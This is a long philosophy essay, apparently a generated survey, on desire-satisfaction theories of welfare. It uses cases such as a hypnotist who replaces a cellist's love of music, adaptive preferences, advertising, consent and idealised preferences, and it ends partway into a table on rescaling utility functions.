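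Some desire theorists see no need for such adjustments. Barrett defends the totalist version of the theory, on which a person's satisfactions and frustrations add up, against Van der Deijl and Brouwer. They had objected that no desire theory can plausibly explain how gaining or losing desires affects someone's welfare.

### Replacing people and replacing preferences

Dietz suggests that the ethics of creating people might offer better models for the reactive view, and St. Jules develops this idea in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. Person-affecting views follow Narveson's slogan, which favours making people happy but not creating happy people. A *preference-affecting view* applies the same rule to individual preferences.

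The comparison draws on a familiar objection to adding up happiness. Suppose a woman has 50 units of happiness ahead of her, and someone could painlessly kill her and create another person who would enjoy 60. If only the total matters, replacing her would be an improvement. Most people disagree, because the second person's happiness does not compensate the woman. A person-affecting view can explain this by denying that a possible person's happiness is a reason to create them.

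St. Jules likens the killer, who replaces the woman, to a pill that would replace all of a happy man's attachments with a single desire to read about science. By stipulation, his new satisfactions outweigh everything he loses, including any frustrated wish to stay as he is. This rules out a defence like Yu's, which relied on Faith's hidden desires.

St. Jules thinks the new attitudes shouldn't be able to outweigh the old ones, because the new ones exist only if the man takes the pill. If he refuses, he never has them, so nothing he cares about has been ignored. By contrast, a young man who spends all his savings does neglect his future wants, because he will have them at seventy whatever he does.

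The post connects this to the Platinum Rule, which is to treat others as they want to be treated. Leaving the man alone treats him as he wants throughout his life, whereas forcing him to take the pill goes against his wishes at the time, even if he is grateful later.

A moral rule against manipulating people might also protect him, but St. Jules finds this unsatisfactory. A rule about what I may do doesn't by itself give me a reason to stop someone else. And if the pill really would be better for the man, the purpose of the rule is puzzling. Saying that his old and new attitudes are too different to compare doesn't help either, since we would then have no reason to prevent the change. Arneson accepts a similar conclusion. He thinks that if a friend accidentally took such a pill, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

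### Which preferences count

Preference-affecting views differ in which preferences they count, and therefore in how much they protect Nora. *Presentist* versions count only preferences that already exist, so they have the same difficulty with her brother's order as other views that count only present desires.

*Necessitarian* versions count only preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Their verdicts closely match those of Dietz's choice-relative view: the hypnotist should ignore the longing on Monday but not on Tuesday, and Nora's brother should count it on both days. If we treat necessitarianism as a rule for choosing acts, we don't have to say that Nora's welfare varies with the evaluator. But it would still give the doctor little reason to save the newborn for the child's own sake.

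Alice's case is a problem for both versions. Her concern for Bobby doesn't exist before the adoption and won't exist if his parents survive, so neither version counts it. Yet if she adopts him, she will wish for his sake that they had lived. St. Jules therefore prefers an actualist version, which judges each outcome by the preferences people would have in it. If Alice adopts Bobby, she prefers the outcome in which his parents survive, and in that outcome she has no such concern and so no objection. Their survival is therefore better on behalf of her concern, and Bobby's death in addition to theirs would be worse.

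This test is less helpful to Nora. If the hypnotist leaves her alone, all her preferences on the matter favour that outcome. If he hypnotises her, Monday's wish to go on playing the cello counts against what he did, but her years of longing for the book count in its favour. If the longing is strong enough, the preferences in that life favour the hypnosis on balance. Each outcome is then best according to the preferences in it, and the test permits both. St. Jules similarly concludes that it is permissible to create someone who would enjoy her life and permissible not to.

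The test would rule out a hypnosis that left Nora's preferences opposed to it on balance, but the hypnotist can pass the test by making the longing stronger. St. Jules isn't satisfied with existing actualist views either, and notes that most of them can allow people to be replaced when there are more than two options.

In Bykvist's marriage case, you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single, so neither outcome is best according to the preference you would have in it. St. Jules suggests choosing the outcome you would mind less. That means marrying if your wish to be single would have a strength of 3 once you were married, while your wish to be married would have a strength of 7 if you stayed single. This answer is sensible if the two strengths are comparable, but comparing them requires the kind of common scale that Nora's two utility functions lacked.

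### Objections to preference-affecting views

The Platinum Rule doesn't specify *when* someone must want the treatment. If we go by what a person wants now, we will ignore changes of mind that we know are coming. If we go by what he would want after we did nothing, we should let him swallow the science pill by accident, because he will be glad of it afterwards. A necessitarian can avoid both results by counting changes of mind that will happen whatever we do, but not the man's later gladness, which depends on our failure to stop him.

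Preference-affecting views are also person-affecting, because someone who will never exist has no preferences to satisfy. St. Jules expects these views to give less priority to reducing human extinction risk than views that count the happiness of all possible future people. Anyone who thinks it would be a great loss if those people never lived will see this as a reason to reject preference-affecting views.

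A compromise view would give new satisfactions some weight but require a larger gain before they could justify replacing old attachments. St. Jules thinks this would still impose too much on people. It would also give Nora only limited protection, since the hypnotist could meet a higher threshold by creating a stronger longing.

Finally, some replacements of preferences seem clearly good. Parents help their children develop new interests, and a person whose first love ends may come to love someone else. A defender of preference-affecting views can often explain these cases by appealing to wants that people have anyway, such as a child's wish to make friends. She could add that a child may be disposed to enjoy football before he has played it, in which case his parents help him discover an attitude he already has.

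But if such dispositions count, the hypnotist could claim that Nora was always disposed to love *The Song of Roland*. Perhaps she would have loved it if she had read it. If he can show only that she was disposed to want it if hypnotized, the claim is much weaker, since almost anyone could be disposed to want almost anything in that sense. A defender who counts dispositions therefore needs to explain why it matters whether a desire comes from reading a poem or from hypnosis.

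## How the origin of a preference matters

Hypnosis made Nora long for *The Song of Roland*, but her love of the cello had a cause too. Suppose her mother signed her up for lessons when she was six, made her practise and praised her when she did. Nora complained for a year, but by eight she refused to go on holiday without the instrument. She never consented to this. If an imposed preference is one that someone else gives a person without her consent, then her mother imposed the love of the cello that the hypnotist later replaced.

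The difference can't be that Nora chose one of these preferences. Nobody chooses her first preferences, because she would need other preferences to choose by. But there are other differences:

- The lessons worked by letting Nora find out what playing the cello was like. If she had been tone-deaf, they would probably have failed. The hypnosis would have worked just as well with a stamp catalogue.
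- The lessons displaced very little, since a six-year-old has few settled aims. When the hypnotist came along, Nora had a quartet and a concert in two weeks.
- The lessons left her able to change her mind. At twelve she could have compared the cello with football and given it up.

These differences are real but matters of degree, and many ordinary preferences resemble the longing for the book in at least one way. A child in a family of Red Sox fans would probably have supported another team if she had grown up in another city. Someone who has bought the same tea for years may prefer it out of habit, without having compared it with others. A persuasive friend can lead a person to set aside as much of their life as a hypnotist can.

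### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Adaptive preferences adjust to what a person thinks she can get.

Elster raises the fox as a problem for utilitarians. They want to distribute things according to what people want, but the distribution may already have shaped those wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian will say he loses nothing by going without. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get any. Similarly, women in a village that has never had a school for girls might say they have no interest in reading. If an official gave this as his reason for not building one, his argument would be circular.

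Readers of the fable can confuse a false belief with a changed desire. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and he might happily eat some if they fell to the ground. But he could instead have stopped wanting grapes, or even come to want not to eat them, without any false belief about how they taste. A desire theorist would find this change harder to criticise, because a fox who wants not to eat grapes, and doesn't eat any, has a satisfied desire.

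Adaptive preferences needn't be imposed, since nobody set out to change what the fox wants. But someone can use adaptation to impose a preference. Suppose that instead of hypnotising Nora, the man has her cello stolen, breaks up her quartet, and leaves the poem by her bed. A year later she says that music never meant much to her, and she reads every evening. He has got the same result as he would have by hypnosis, but by changing only her circumstances.

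Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which a person deliberately changes what she wants. Suppose Nora injures her hand and can never play the cello again. She might find herself saying that it had always bored her. Or she might admit how much she loved it, decide that longing for it would ruin her life, and join a choir in the hope of coming to care about singing. Either way, her desires come to fit her circumstances. If she plans the change, she knows what she is doing and why. But she could hardly go on calling the cello boring if she realised that she did so only because she could no longer play.

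This suggests that adaptation is objectionable because it is hidden, so the person has no chance to decide whether to accept it. The hypnotist's secrecy would be objectionable for the same reason. However, many harmless preferences have hidden causes. A man may like a certain soup because his grandmother made it, though he has long forgotten this. Openness also isn't enough to make an influence acceptable, since the hypnotist could have told Nora his plan and then tied her to a chair.

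In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. In Bruckner's view, they differ from the irrational ones in how the person appraises them. Nora can recognise that she would never have taken up singing without the injury and still be glad that she loves it. If the fox admitted to himself why he had turned against the grapes, he probably wouldn't stand by his opinion of them.

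Appraisal distinguishes these two cases well, but it is hard to say how demanding it should be. People can approve of inconsistent preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. But if a person had to know everything about the alternatives before her approval counted, nobody's approval would count. A woman in the village who has never read anything might sincerely approve of her lack of interest in reading. Her preference may be rational given what she knows, but the official would still be wrong to rely on it, because he can learn little from it about what a school would do for her.

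It is also unclear whether adaptation itself ever makes a preference bad for someone. Suppose a second woman in the village is equally uninterested in reading, but would have been so even in a city full of schools. If we think only the first woman loses out, it is presumably because she would have loved books if she had been able to read them. But then she would have lost out just as much if her preferences hadn't adapted and she had spent her life wishing she could read. Her loss comes from the missing school, though the adaptation makes it harder for others to notice and spares her some frustration.

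### Being made to fit

Nora did have access to books, and nobody took anything from her except through the hypnosis, so the objection in her case must be to the alteration itself. Rosati, who thought that hypnosis could leave people with concerns that are alien to them, offers a reason for this objection. She holds that something can be good for a person only if it suits that person. It isn't enough that someone could get them to care about it, because a surgeon or a sect could perhaps get them to care about almost anything.

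A defender of the hypnotist can argue that the book does suit Nora by Tuesday, because she badly wants it. Rosati answers that this is the wrong kind of fit, because the hypnotist changed Nora to suit the book. In the Grimms' *Cinderella*, a stepsister cuts off her toe to fit into the slipper, but nobody would say that she has found the right shoe.

This idea doesn't require the desire theory. People who think a good life consists in developing one's nature can also say that a person's good must depend on what she is already like. But both they and Rosati need to explain how this applies to someone who is still growing. Nora's mother also helped make her someone the cello suited. The lessons seem like the growth of a foot and the hypnosis like cutting off a toe, but we can say this only if we already know which changes count as growth.

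Besides, the stepsister now needs shoes that fit the foot she has. Giving her a pair in her old size, on the grounds that the change should never have happened, would not be kind. Similarly, Rosati's claim is a better argument against hypnotising Nora than for thinking that the book doesn't benefit her once she wants it.

### Arneson's pill and the education of children

The earlier story of a pill that makes a happy man want only to read about science is adapted from an example Richard Arneson gave in 2006. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes the original, in which Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately replace his desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and watching television. He is assured that he would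 be better off over his life as a whole, as measured by his own attitudes.

There are at least two objections to this pill. Arneson would lose his attachment to Sam and everyone else he loves, and his new tastes seem worse than his old ones. We can separate these objections because, according to the forum post, the new life could be almost anything, including starting a new family in another country or making art. If the pill turned him into a devoted father and a painter, we could hardly object to his tastes, but he would still have abandoned Sam.

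Education could instil poor tastes in pupils without replacing anything they already loved. Imagine a school that raises children to want only undemanding work and television, because both will be easy for them to get. The children are too young to have given up a spouse or a vocation. Most parents would still be appalled, but if welfare consists only in satisfied desires, it isn't obvious what they should object to.

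Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives desire theorists two answers. He imagines that he enjoys Muzak, a bland background music, while his twin enjoys Mozart. If their desires are equally strong, an hour of the music each enjoys leaves them equally well off. But he will probably get bored with Muzak, and he may never want it as intensely as his twin does Mozart. More demanding tastes tend to bring more satisfaction in the long run, so a school should usually teach those.

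Heathwood accepts that this depends on circumstances. Someone who will never be able to afford concerts and fine dinners may be better off with plainer tastes. It seems to follow that a school in a poor district has some reason to teach its pupils not to want much, deliberately fitting their desires to what they are likely to get. A desire theorist can reply that teachers are bad at predicting what their pupils will be able to get, and that pupils who want more may end up getting more. These are good practical reasons against such teaching, but they would no longer apply if teachers' predictions were reliable.

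Heathwood's other answer is that we care about more than welfare. He thinks that the man in Rawls's example, who wants only to count blades of grass, may be very well off, but that his life contains little excellence. Lives can also differ in virtue, dignity and achievement. Parents want these things for their children too, so they might reject the school even if convinced its pupils would be well off.

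If this is right, our dislike of Arneson's pill is weak evidence about his welfare, because much of it may be a reaction to how little he will achieve. That reaction doesn't give us an objection to what happened to Nora, because reading a medieval epic is at least as excellent as many things people do with their evenings.

### Wants that sellers create

Advertisers also create wants that they can satisfy. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that we can't justify production by appealing to wants that production itself creates. Suppose a firm uses advertising to make people want a gadget and then sells it to them. If the firm had never existed, they wouldn't have had the gadget, but they wouldn't have wanted it either.

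Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that nearly all our wants come from other people. Nobody wanted to hear a string quartet before composers started writing them. If wants caused by other people didn't count, most of what Nora cares about, including her music, would be unimportant.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only innate wants matter. It is less effective against the narrower complaint that the firm can't take credit for meeting a need it created. A critic might say that a composer offers people music they may dislike, while the firm produces the desire along with the gadget. But advertisers usually have less control than this suggests, since plenty of heavily advertised products fail. Most advertising seems to influence people more than playing them music would, but less than hypnotising them would.

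As with the woman who grew fond of roses, the narrower complaint depends on whether gaining a want and having it satisfied leaves someone better off than she was without the want. It doesn't really depend on who created the want either.

Heathwood considers a late-night viewer whom television advertisements have persuaded that he wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. Such a person often loses interest before the device arrives. It then does him no good, on a theory that counts a desire only while the person has it. Or he may still want it but have spent more than he could afford, which frustrates his other desires and leaves him worse off overall. Heathwood thinks the viewer is better off if he can afford the device and remains pleased with it. An objectionable process doesn't by itself make the resulting desire defective.

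Some people will feel that the viewer doesn't *really* want the device. Heathwood can make sense of this only as the claim that the desire conflicts with many of the viewer's other desires. If it does, satisfying it will frustrate them, and the desire theory already counts that against satisfying it. Heathwood keeps this inclusive approach in later work, counting desires that aren't autonomous along with those that are.

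This account of what someone really wants fits advertising better than it fits thorough indoctrination. A viewer's other desires survive the advertisement and can conflict with the new one. But if a sect replaced everything a recruit cared about, his new desires would have nothing to conflict with and would count as entirely authentic. Nora's hypnotist did something similar when he removed her wish to play the cello. Had he left it, it would have competed with the poem for her evenings, and her longing would have seemed less authentic. It is hard to believe that removing that wish made the longing more truly hers.

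### Discounting desires with bad causes

Someone who thinks Heathwood is too lenient could restrict the desire theory to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause. Dietz objects that even a hypnotised person gains from getting what she now wants, which is why it was plausible that the book benefits Nora on Tuesday.

Dietz also points out that a causal restriction leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because people could still benefit from new satisfied desires that had acceptable causes. A charming friend might talk to Nora every evening about another thing that is free and plentiful, such as moss, clouds or the sound of rain, and she might come to care a little about each. If conversation is an acceptable cause, every evening adds to her welfare, even if the new interests give her no pleasure. Anyone who doubts that we benefit people just by giving them desires that the world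 already satisfies will doubt this too.

A milder restriction would give badly caused desires less weight. Suppose Nora's wish to play the cello has a strength of 10 and her longing for the book has a strength of 20, and that desires caused by hypnosis count for a quarter. If we leave out any frustration of the wish that the hypnosis erased, her welfare is as follows:

| Outcome | Calculation | Welfare |
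|---|---|---|
| No hypnosis, cello | 10 | 10 |
| Hypnosis, no book | −20 × 1/4 | −5 |
| Hypnosis, book | 20 × 1/4 | 5 |

This looks promising. The book benefits Nora on Tuesday, raising her from −5 to 5, but she would have been better off if the hypnotist had left her alone. As with Faith's pill, though, a strong enough longing would reverse the result. A longing of strength 50 would give her 12.5.

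The discount also applies when a created desire goes unsatisfied. If he gave Nora a craving that nothing could satisfy, it would count for only a quarter of its strength, however badly she wanted relief. And because the cause of a desire never changes, the discount would be permanent. We could let the discount shrink as the craving became part of her life, but then the craving's role in her life would matter as well as its origin.

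### Consent, endorsement and wishes about methods

The origin of a preference may be more useful for deciding whether someone was entitled to create it. We could ask whether the person who has the preference consented beforehand, whether she approves afterwards, or whether the change went against her wishes about how her preferences should change.

Two converts offer another comparison, besides Nora as a child and as an adult. Daniel visits a church out of curiosity, argues with its members for a year, and ends up wanting a religious life. Simon accepts an invitation from a sect, whose members keep him awake and away from his friends until he wants the same kind of life. Both are now grateful that they converted.

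| Test | Nora at six | Daniel | Simon | Nora as an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Later endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the hypnotist makes her approve |
| Wishes about methods | No clear answer | Passes | Fails | Fails, unless she would welcome hypnosis |

Requiring consent gives the expected answer about the hypnotist, and there are also practical reasons to require it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that people tend to end up worse off when others override their consent, and that this undermines trust and cooperation. Even a well-meaning hypnotist could be wrong about what will benefit Nora, and if such hypnotists were common, people would have reason to be wary of accepting dinner invitations.

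But Daniel agreed only to talk to people. If they had asked him on the first day whether he consented to becoming religious, he would have laughed. If consent to the conversations is enough, we need to know how conversation differs from other methods. If he had to consent to the outcome, most changes of mind would fail the test, because people rarely know in advance what will persuade them.

The test is even less suitable for children. A six-year-old can't give informed consent to lessons that will shape what she loves, but exempting children from the test would allow her parents to hypnotise her into loving the cello. The forum post observes that children are often misinformed about what will happen to them and how they will feel about it. Adults can therefore sometimes override a child's wishes for the sake of attitudes that she already has, or will have regardless of what they do. This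 justifies teaching her to read, since reading will help her get nearly anything she later wants. It doesn't allow Nora's mother to justify the music lessons by Nora's later love of the cello, which exists only because of the lessons.

Later endorsement handles ordinary upbringing much better, because most adults are glad someone taught them things they once resisted. Its weakness is that the process that creates a preference can also create the endorsement. The sect made Simon grateful as well as devout, and the hypnotist could easily make Nora approve of what he did. It might help to require that people know how they acquired the preference. If Nora found the hypnotist's notes and was disgusted, that would count against him. But this requirement would not rule out Simon's preference, because he remembers exactly what the sect did and thanks its members for it.

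We could instead require that the endorsement come from a different process than the preference. But Simon's new friends, reading and habits all came from the sect. We couldn't decide which of them disqualify his approval without already knowing which influences are acceptable, and later endorsement was supposed to be our test for that.

A person's own meta-preferences about methods are a better test for adults. Before his first visit, Daniel was willing to let arguments change him, while Simon would have been horrified by what the sect had planned. We needn't decide which methods are acceptable for everybody, because people can differ. One person with an injured hand might hate the idea of deceiving herself into thinking that she never loved music, while another might be happy for her disappointment to fade by any means. The test must use the wishes people have before the process begins,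 or the hypnotist could start by removing Nora's objection to hypnosis.

These wishes have causes too. A man who grew up in the sect may think that going without sleep is a proper way to overcome doubt, so he would pass the test that Simon fails. This result is uncomfortable, but it may be right about the adult, because he accepts the method, and someone who stopped him from using it would be imposing her own view of how people should change. If anything went wrong, it probably happened in his childhood.

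Small children have few wishes about how their preferences should change, so we need a standard for them that doesn't rest on their present wishes. One possibility is that an upbringing should leave a child able to examine what she was taught and to give it up. Parents can meet this standard while teaching their daughter the cello or their religion, but not if they punish every question, even if she is later grateful for her upbringing.

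Adults' wishes about how their preferences may be changed also explain why the friend who talked about the poem over dinner seemed to do nothing wrong. Nora was willing to let a friend's enthusiasm influence her, but not to let anyone hypnotise her.

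## Idealised preferences the person never had

Someone can also satisfy a preference Nora never had without hypnotising her or changing her in any other way. Suppose her brother is sure she would want *The Song of Roland* if she knew what it was like, so he puts a copy on her shelf. She still has no interest in the poem. If he is right, he has satisfied an idealised preference, one she would have under better conditions.

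Many philosophers think idealised preferences are a better guide to a person's welfare than her actual ones. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, described this as the dominant kind of preference theory in philosophy and listed adherents from Mill and Sidgwick to Rawls. A desire theorist troubled by the hypnotist might hope that idealisation would help, since an informed Nora seems unlikely to want what hypnosis made her long for.

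### Manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for her, so he had to explain how someone can want things that are bad for her. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he answered that such a person's deeper preferences conflict with what she is now trying to achieve.

Harsanyi therefore distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences from her *true* preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that make it hard to choose rationally. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. He thought utilitarians should go by true preferences.

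Harsanyi found it absurd that we should have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as to help them satisfy sensible ones. Hedonists can call a want irrational if its object won't bring pleasure, but preference utilitarians have no such outside standard. Harsanyi instead asked what the person would want under better conditions, which let him criticise her wants without appealing to anybody else's.

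He also wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, even when they are a person's true preferences, but for a different reason. He thought our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person could never oblige us to help him hurt another. This doesn't imply that the sadist is mistaken about his own good, or that deep down he wants to be kind.

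Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and have even less about their true ones. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* lists the difficulty of reconstructing such preferences among five prominent objections it tries to answer. Nora's brother, for example, may be wrong about what she would like.

### Mistakes about means and differences in ends

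Correcting a preference is easiest to justify when someone is mistaken about how to get what she wants. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass that contains poison, not water. In another example, someone wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Neither person has to change their aims. The first wanted to quench her thirst and stay alive all along.

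Information can also change what a person wants for its own sake. If Nora read the poem, she might come to love it, though nothing she wanted beforehand required her to own a copy. She would then have a new aim rather than a better way to achieve an old one. Harsanyi's appeal to deeper preferences fits the poisoned glass well, but it is less clear how it fits Nora, because her indifference to the poem doesn't conflict with anything else she wants.

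It can be hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. An angry man may want revenge because he wrongly believes it will bring him peace, and stop wanting it when he learns that it won't. Or he may want it for its own sake and stop wanting it once he calms down. Both changes count as corrections under Harsanyi's definition, but the man was wrong about a fact only in the first case.

### What an informed self would want her to want

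A fully informed person might have different needs from the person she was before. Railton (1986) points out in *Moral Realism* that someone who knew everything would not want more information for herself, but might want it for her actual, less informed self.

He therefore asks us to take a person, A, and imagine A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, has unlimited imagination, and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. A+ then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it would satisfy one of these wants.

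Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. He might still want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear liquids, drinks some and feels better. Both men act on their wants, but Tad does better because his wants are closer to his interests.

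A+'s preference for A is about A's preferences, so it is a meta-preference, though A himself may never have had it. David Lewis also gave meta-preferences a central role in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions, and he took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. By this standard, Frankfurt's unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't value it.

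Lewis was analysing value in general, and we might desire to desire something that does us no good, such as justice in a distant country. Railton was defining what is good for one person, but his account may face the same difficulty, because an informed person could want her actual self to want to give most of her money away for other people's sake. Sobel gives the example of someone who would rather see 10,000 acres of rainforest preserved than get an important boost to her career. He argues that a plausible preference theory of welfare must exclude some concerns, and that the existing ways of deciding which to exclude are inadequate.

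### A treatment she refuses

Suppose Ruth has an eye disease, and her doctor recommends a course of injections. She refuses, because she believes that the injections would blind her and that her eyes will recover without them. In fact she will go blind without the injections and keep her sight with them. An informed Ruth would want her to want the treatment. Her actual utility function gives the outcomes these values:

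| | Keeps her sight | Goes blind |
|---|---|---|
| No injections | 10 | 2 |
| Injections | 9 | 1 |

Ruth expects 10 without the injections and 1 with them, but she would really get 2 without them and 9 with them. The injections would satisfy her own function, in the sense that they would bring about the outcome it ranks higher, even though she refuses them. This assumes that we judge by what would really happen, not by what she expects, and that she doesn't mind how she comes to have the treatment.

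She probably does mind. If injecting her against her will lowers the value of the outcome by 3, forced treatment is worth 9 − 3 = 6. That is better than the 2 she would get if the doctor left her alone, but worse than the 9 she would get if he explained her mistake and she agreed, so forcing her would violate her utility function if an explanation would have worked. If injecting her against her will lowers the value by 8, forced treatment is worth only 1, less than leaving her alone, and would violate her utility function even if nobody could persuade her.

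Suppose instead that Ruth has made no mistake. The injections would save her sight but leave her deaf, and she refuses them because she loves music and would rather go blind. Suppose also that if she vividly understood what both lives would be like, she would want her actual self to want the injections. Giving her the injections would still violate her utility function, because it ranks deafness below blindness.

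The doctor might say he was correcting her utility function. This assumes that the informed ranking has authority over her present one and is still in some sense *hers*. Even if both assumptions are true, he has violated the utility function she has now. Whether he did what was best for her is a separate question.

With the injections, Ruth would be able to see and would still wish that she could hear instead. But the informed Ruth wants her to *want* the injections, and a hypnotist could make her want them. If Railton's account permitted the hypnosis, a meta-preference that Ruth never had would justify imposing a preference on her.

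One answer is that the informed Ruth would take into account how much the actual Ruth would hate hypnosis. A more general answer, from Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, is that to decide what a person's informed self could reasonably want her to want, we have to specify how she could rationally come to want it. The informed self can then recommend only changes that it could justify to her with information she could reliably receive. This rules out hypnosis, but it also means that much of what the informed self knows may make no difference. If no description could convey to Ruth what a life without music would be like, her informed self can't rely on that knowledge.

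### Whether full information changes the judge

Ruth's second case requires an adviser who understands what both blindness and deafness would be like for her. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view from which a person could see all her possible lives as she would see them if she were living them. Rosati doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent.

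In his 1995 review of the article, Kurt Norlin explains the problem by comparing two choices. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

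In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) also concludes that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. Perhaps Ruth cares so much about music partly because she has never discovered how many other things could absorb her. An adviser who knew a hundred possible lives intimately might see music as one pleasant pastime among many, and it isn't obvious that the adviser would be a better judge of it than Ruth.

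Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also suggests that we could require the adviser to know less, for example only what the person herself is capable of knowing. That would be enough in Ruth's first case, where the adviser needs to know only what will happen to her eyes with and without the injections. It helps less in the second, because Ruth may not be capable of knowing in advance what deafness would be like for her.

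Railton anticipated part of this worry. He notes that we often have a fairly definite idea of how a limited change in someone's beliefs would affect her desires. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. Perhaps we can get from A to A+ by a long series of such changes, without imagining an alien mind all at once.

Railton admits that this depends on a big assumption, that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. The order might well matter for Ruth. If she first heard in detail from people who had lost their sight and lived happily, she might stop fearing blindness and pay little attention to anything she later heard about deafness. Starting with people who had lost their hearing might have the opposite effect. Railton also allows that A+ could find several sets of wants equally good for A, but that is different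 from two equally informed versions of Ruth each being sure the other is wrong.

### Whether she would care what her informed self wants

Even if the adviser is possible, she may want things the actual person doesn't care about. In an example from Norlin's review, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with them to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But the woman herself may lack empathy, and then the adviser's wish that she be more tactful may not motivate her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate.

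Murphy likens this objection to a complaint about Rawls that decisions made by imaginary people don't bind real ones. This is serious for desire theorists, who wanted to avoid telling people that things they don't care about are good for them. Rosati also objected to changing people to fit what is available. Idealising doesn't change the person, but it may mean judging her life by the wishes of someone very unlike her.

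Railton's version can answer the chocolate case. A+ considers what to want in A's actual condition, which includes A's tastes, rather than recommending whatever A+ would enjoy. An adviser who loved chocolate would therefore tell the person who hates it to order something else. Railton also thinks we do care what we would want if informed. When someone wonders whether a thing she wants is really good for her, she usually suspects she knows too little or hasn't thought clearly. It would reassure her to learn that she would still want herself to want it if she had all the facts. This seems true of people who have such doubts, but Ruth, in the second case, may have none.

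Rosati also objects that full information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser's recommendation appeals to a meta-preference she already has, so it isn't alien to her. If she has no such wish, though, Beaulieu's reply doesn't show why she should listen to the adviser.

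The informed person's wishes about what other people do may also matter. Sobel proposes that when we take someone into account morally, we should promote whatever she would want us to promote for her sake if she were informed, which may not be her welfare. An informed Ruth might wish that the actual Ruth wanted the injections but still ask the doctor to respect her refusal.

### When an altered person reflects

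Dietz argues that idealising doesn't settle whether to exclude the longing that the hypnotist gave Nora, even though she might lose interest in the book if she knew why she wanted it. A theory can count only the preferences of an informed version of the person as she is now, or it can also count those of informed versions of the people she may become.

Suppose Nora's brother is wrong about what she would like. An informed version of Nora on Monday would then have no reason to want her to long for the book. But Dietz points out that this is only because the theory relies on what her present self would want if informed. He expects it to have the same problems as other theories that leave out future desires, including the one about saving for old age.

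A defender could reply that an informed Nora would know about the coming hypnosis and might want her later self to have the book. Her brother would then benefit her by ordering it. But this depends on whether she cares what her later self gets. A young man who is indifferent to his life at seventy might stay indifferent even if he knew every fact about it.

Suppose we also consult an informed Nora on Tuesday. Her longing doesn't rest on any false belief about the poem or any error in reasoning. If she learned about the hypnosis, she might be disgusted and lose the longing, but she might also decide that she loves the poem anyway. The hypnotist could make this more likely by giving her a wish to keep the longing. As Dietz says, we have no reason to suppose the new desire wouldn't survive fully informed reflection. If it does, it counts under the idealised theory.

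Railton's definition has a similar implication. In a footnote, he ties what is good for a person at a given time to the facts at that time, including facts about her psychology. So on Monday A+ is an informed version of a cellist who doesn't care about the poem, and on Tuesday A+ is an informed version of someone who longs for it. Railton says interests that change over time raise further issues, but he doesn't pursue them.

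Idealising someone's preferences can even favour a change that harmed what they used to care about. Suppose that in Ruth's first case a sect works on her until she no longer values her sight and welcomes blindness as a gift. She knows exactly what the injections would do, and refuses them for that reason. An informed version of her who shares her new aims could want her to keep refusing. To argue that the injections would be good for her, we would have to appeal to what she wanted before the sect changed her, and full information alone gives us no reason to prefer her earlier aims.

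## Comparing a life before and after its preferences change

A defender of the sect might say it did Ruth good, because more of what she wants comes true now that she welcomes blindness. Someone could say the same of Nora, who gets more of what she wants as a reader than she did as a cellist. Both claims compare how well two different sets of preferences are satisfied, so they need a scale that covers both.

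### What rescaling does to the sum

The hypnosis takes Nora from 10 to 2 on her Monday function and from 1 to 20 on her Tuesday function. Since the unit of each function is arbitrary, we can rescale the second:

| Tuesday function multiplied by | Loss on the Monday function | Gain on the Tuesday function | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
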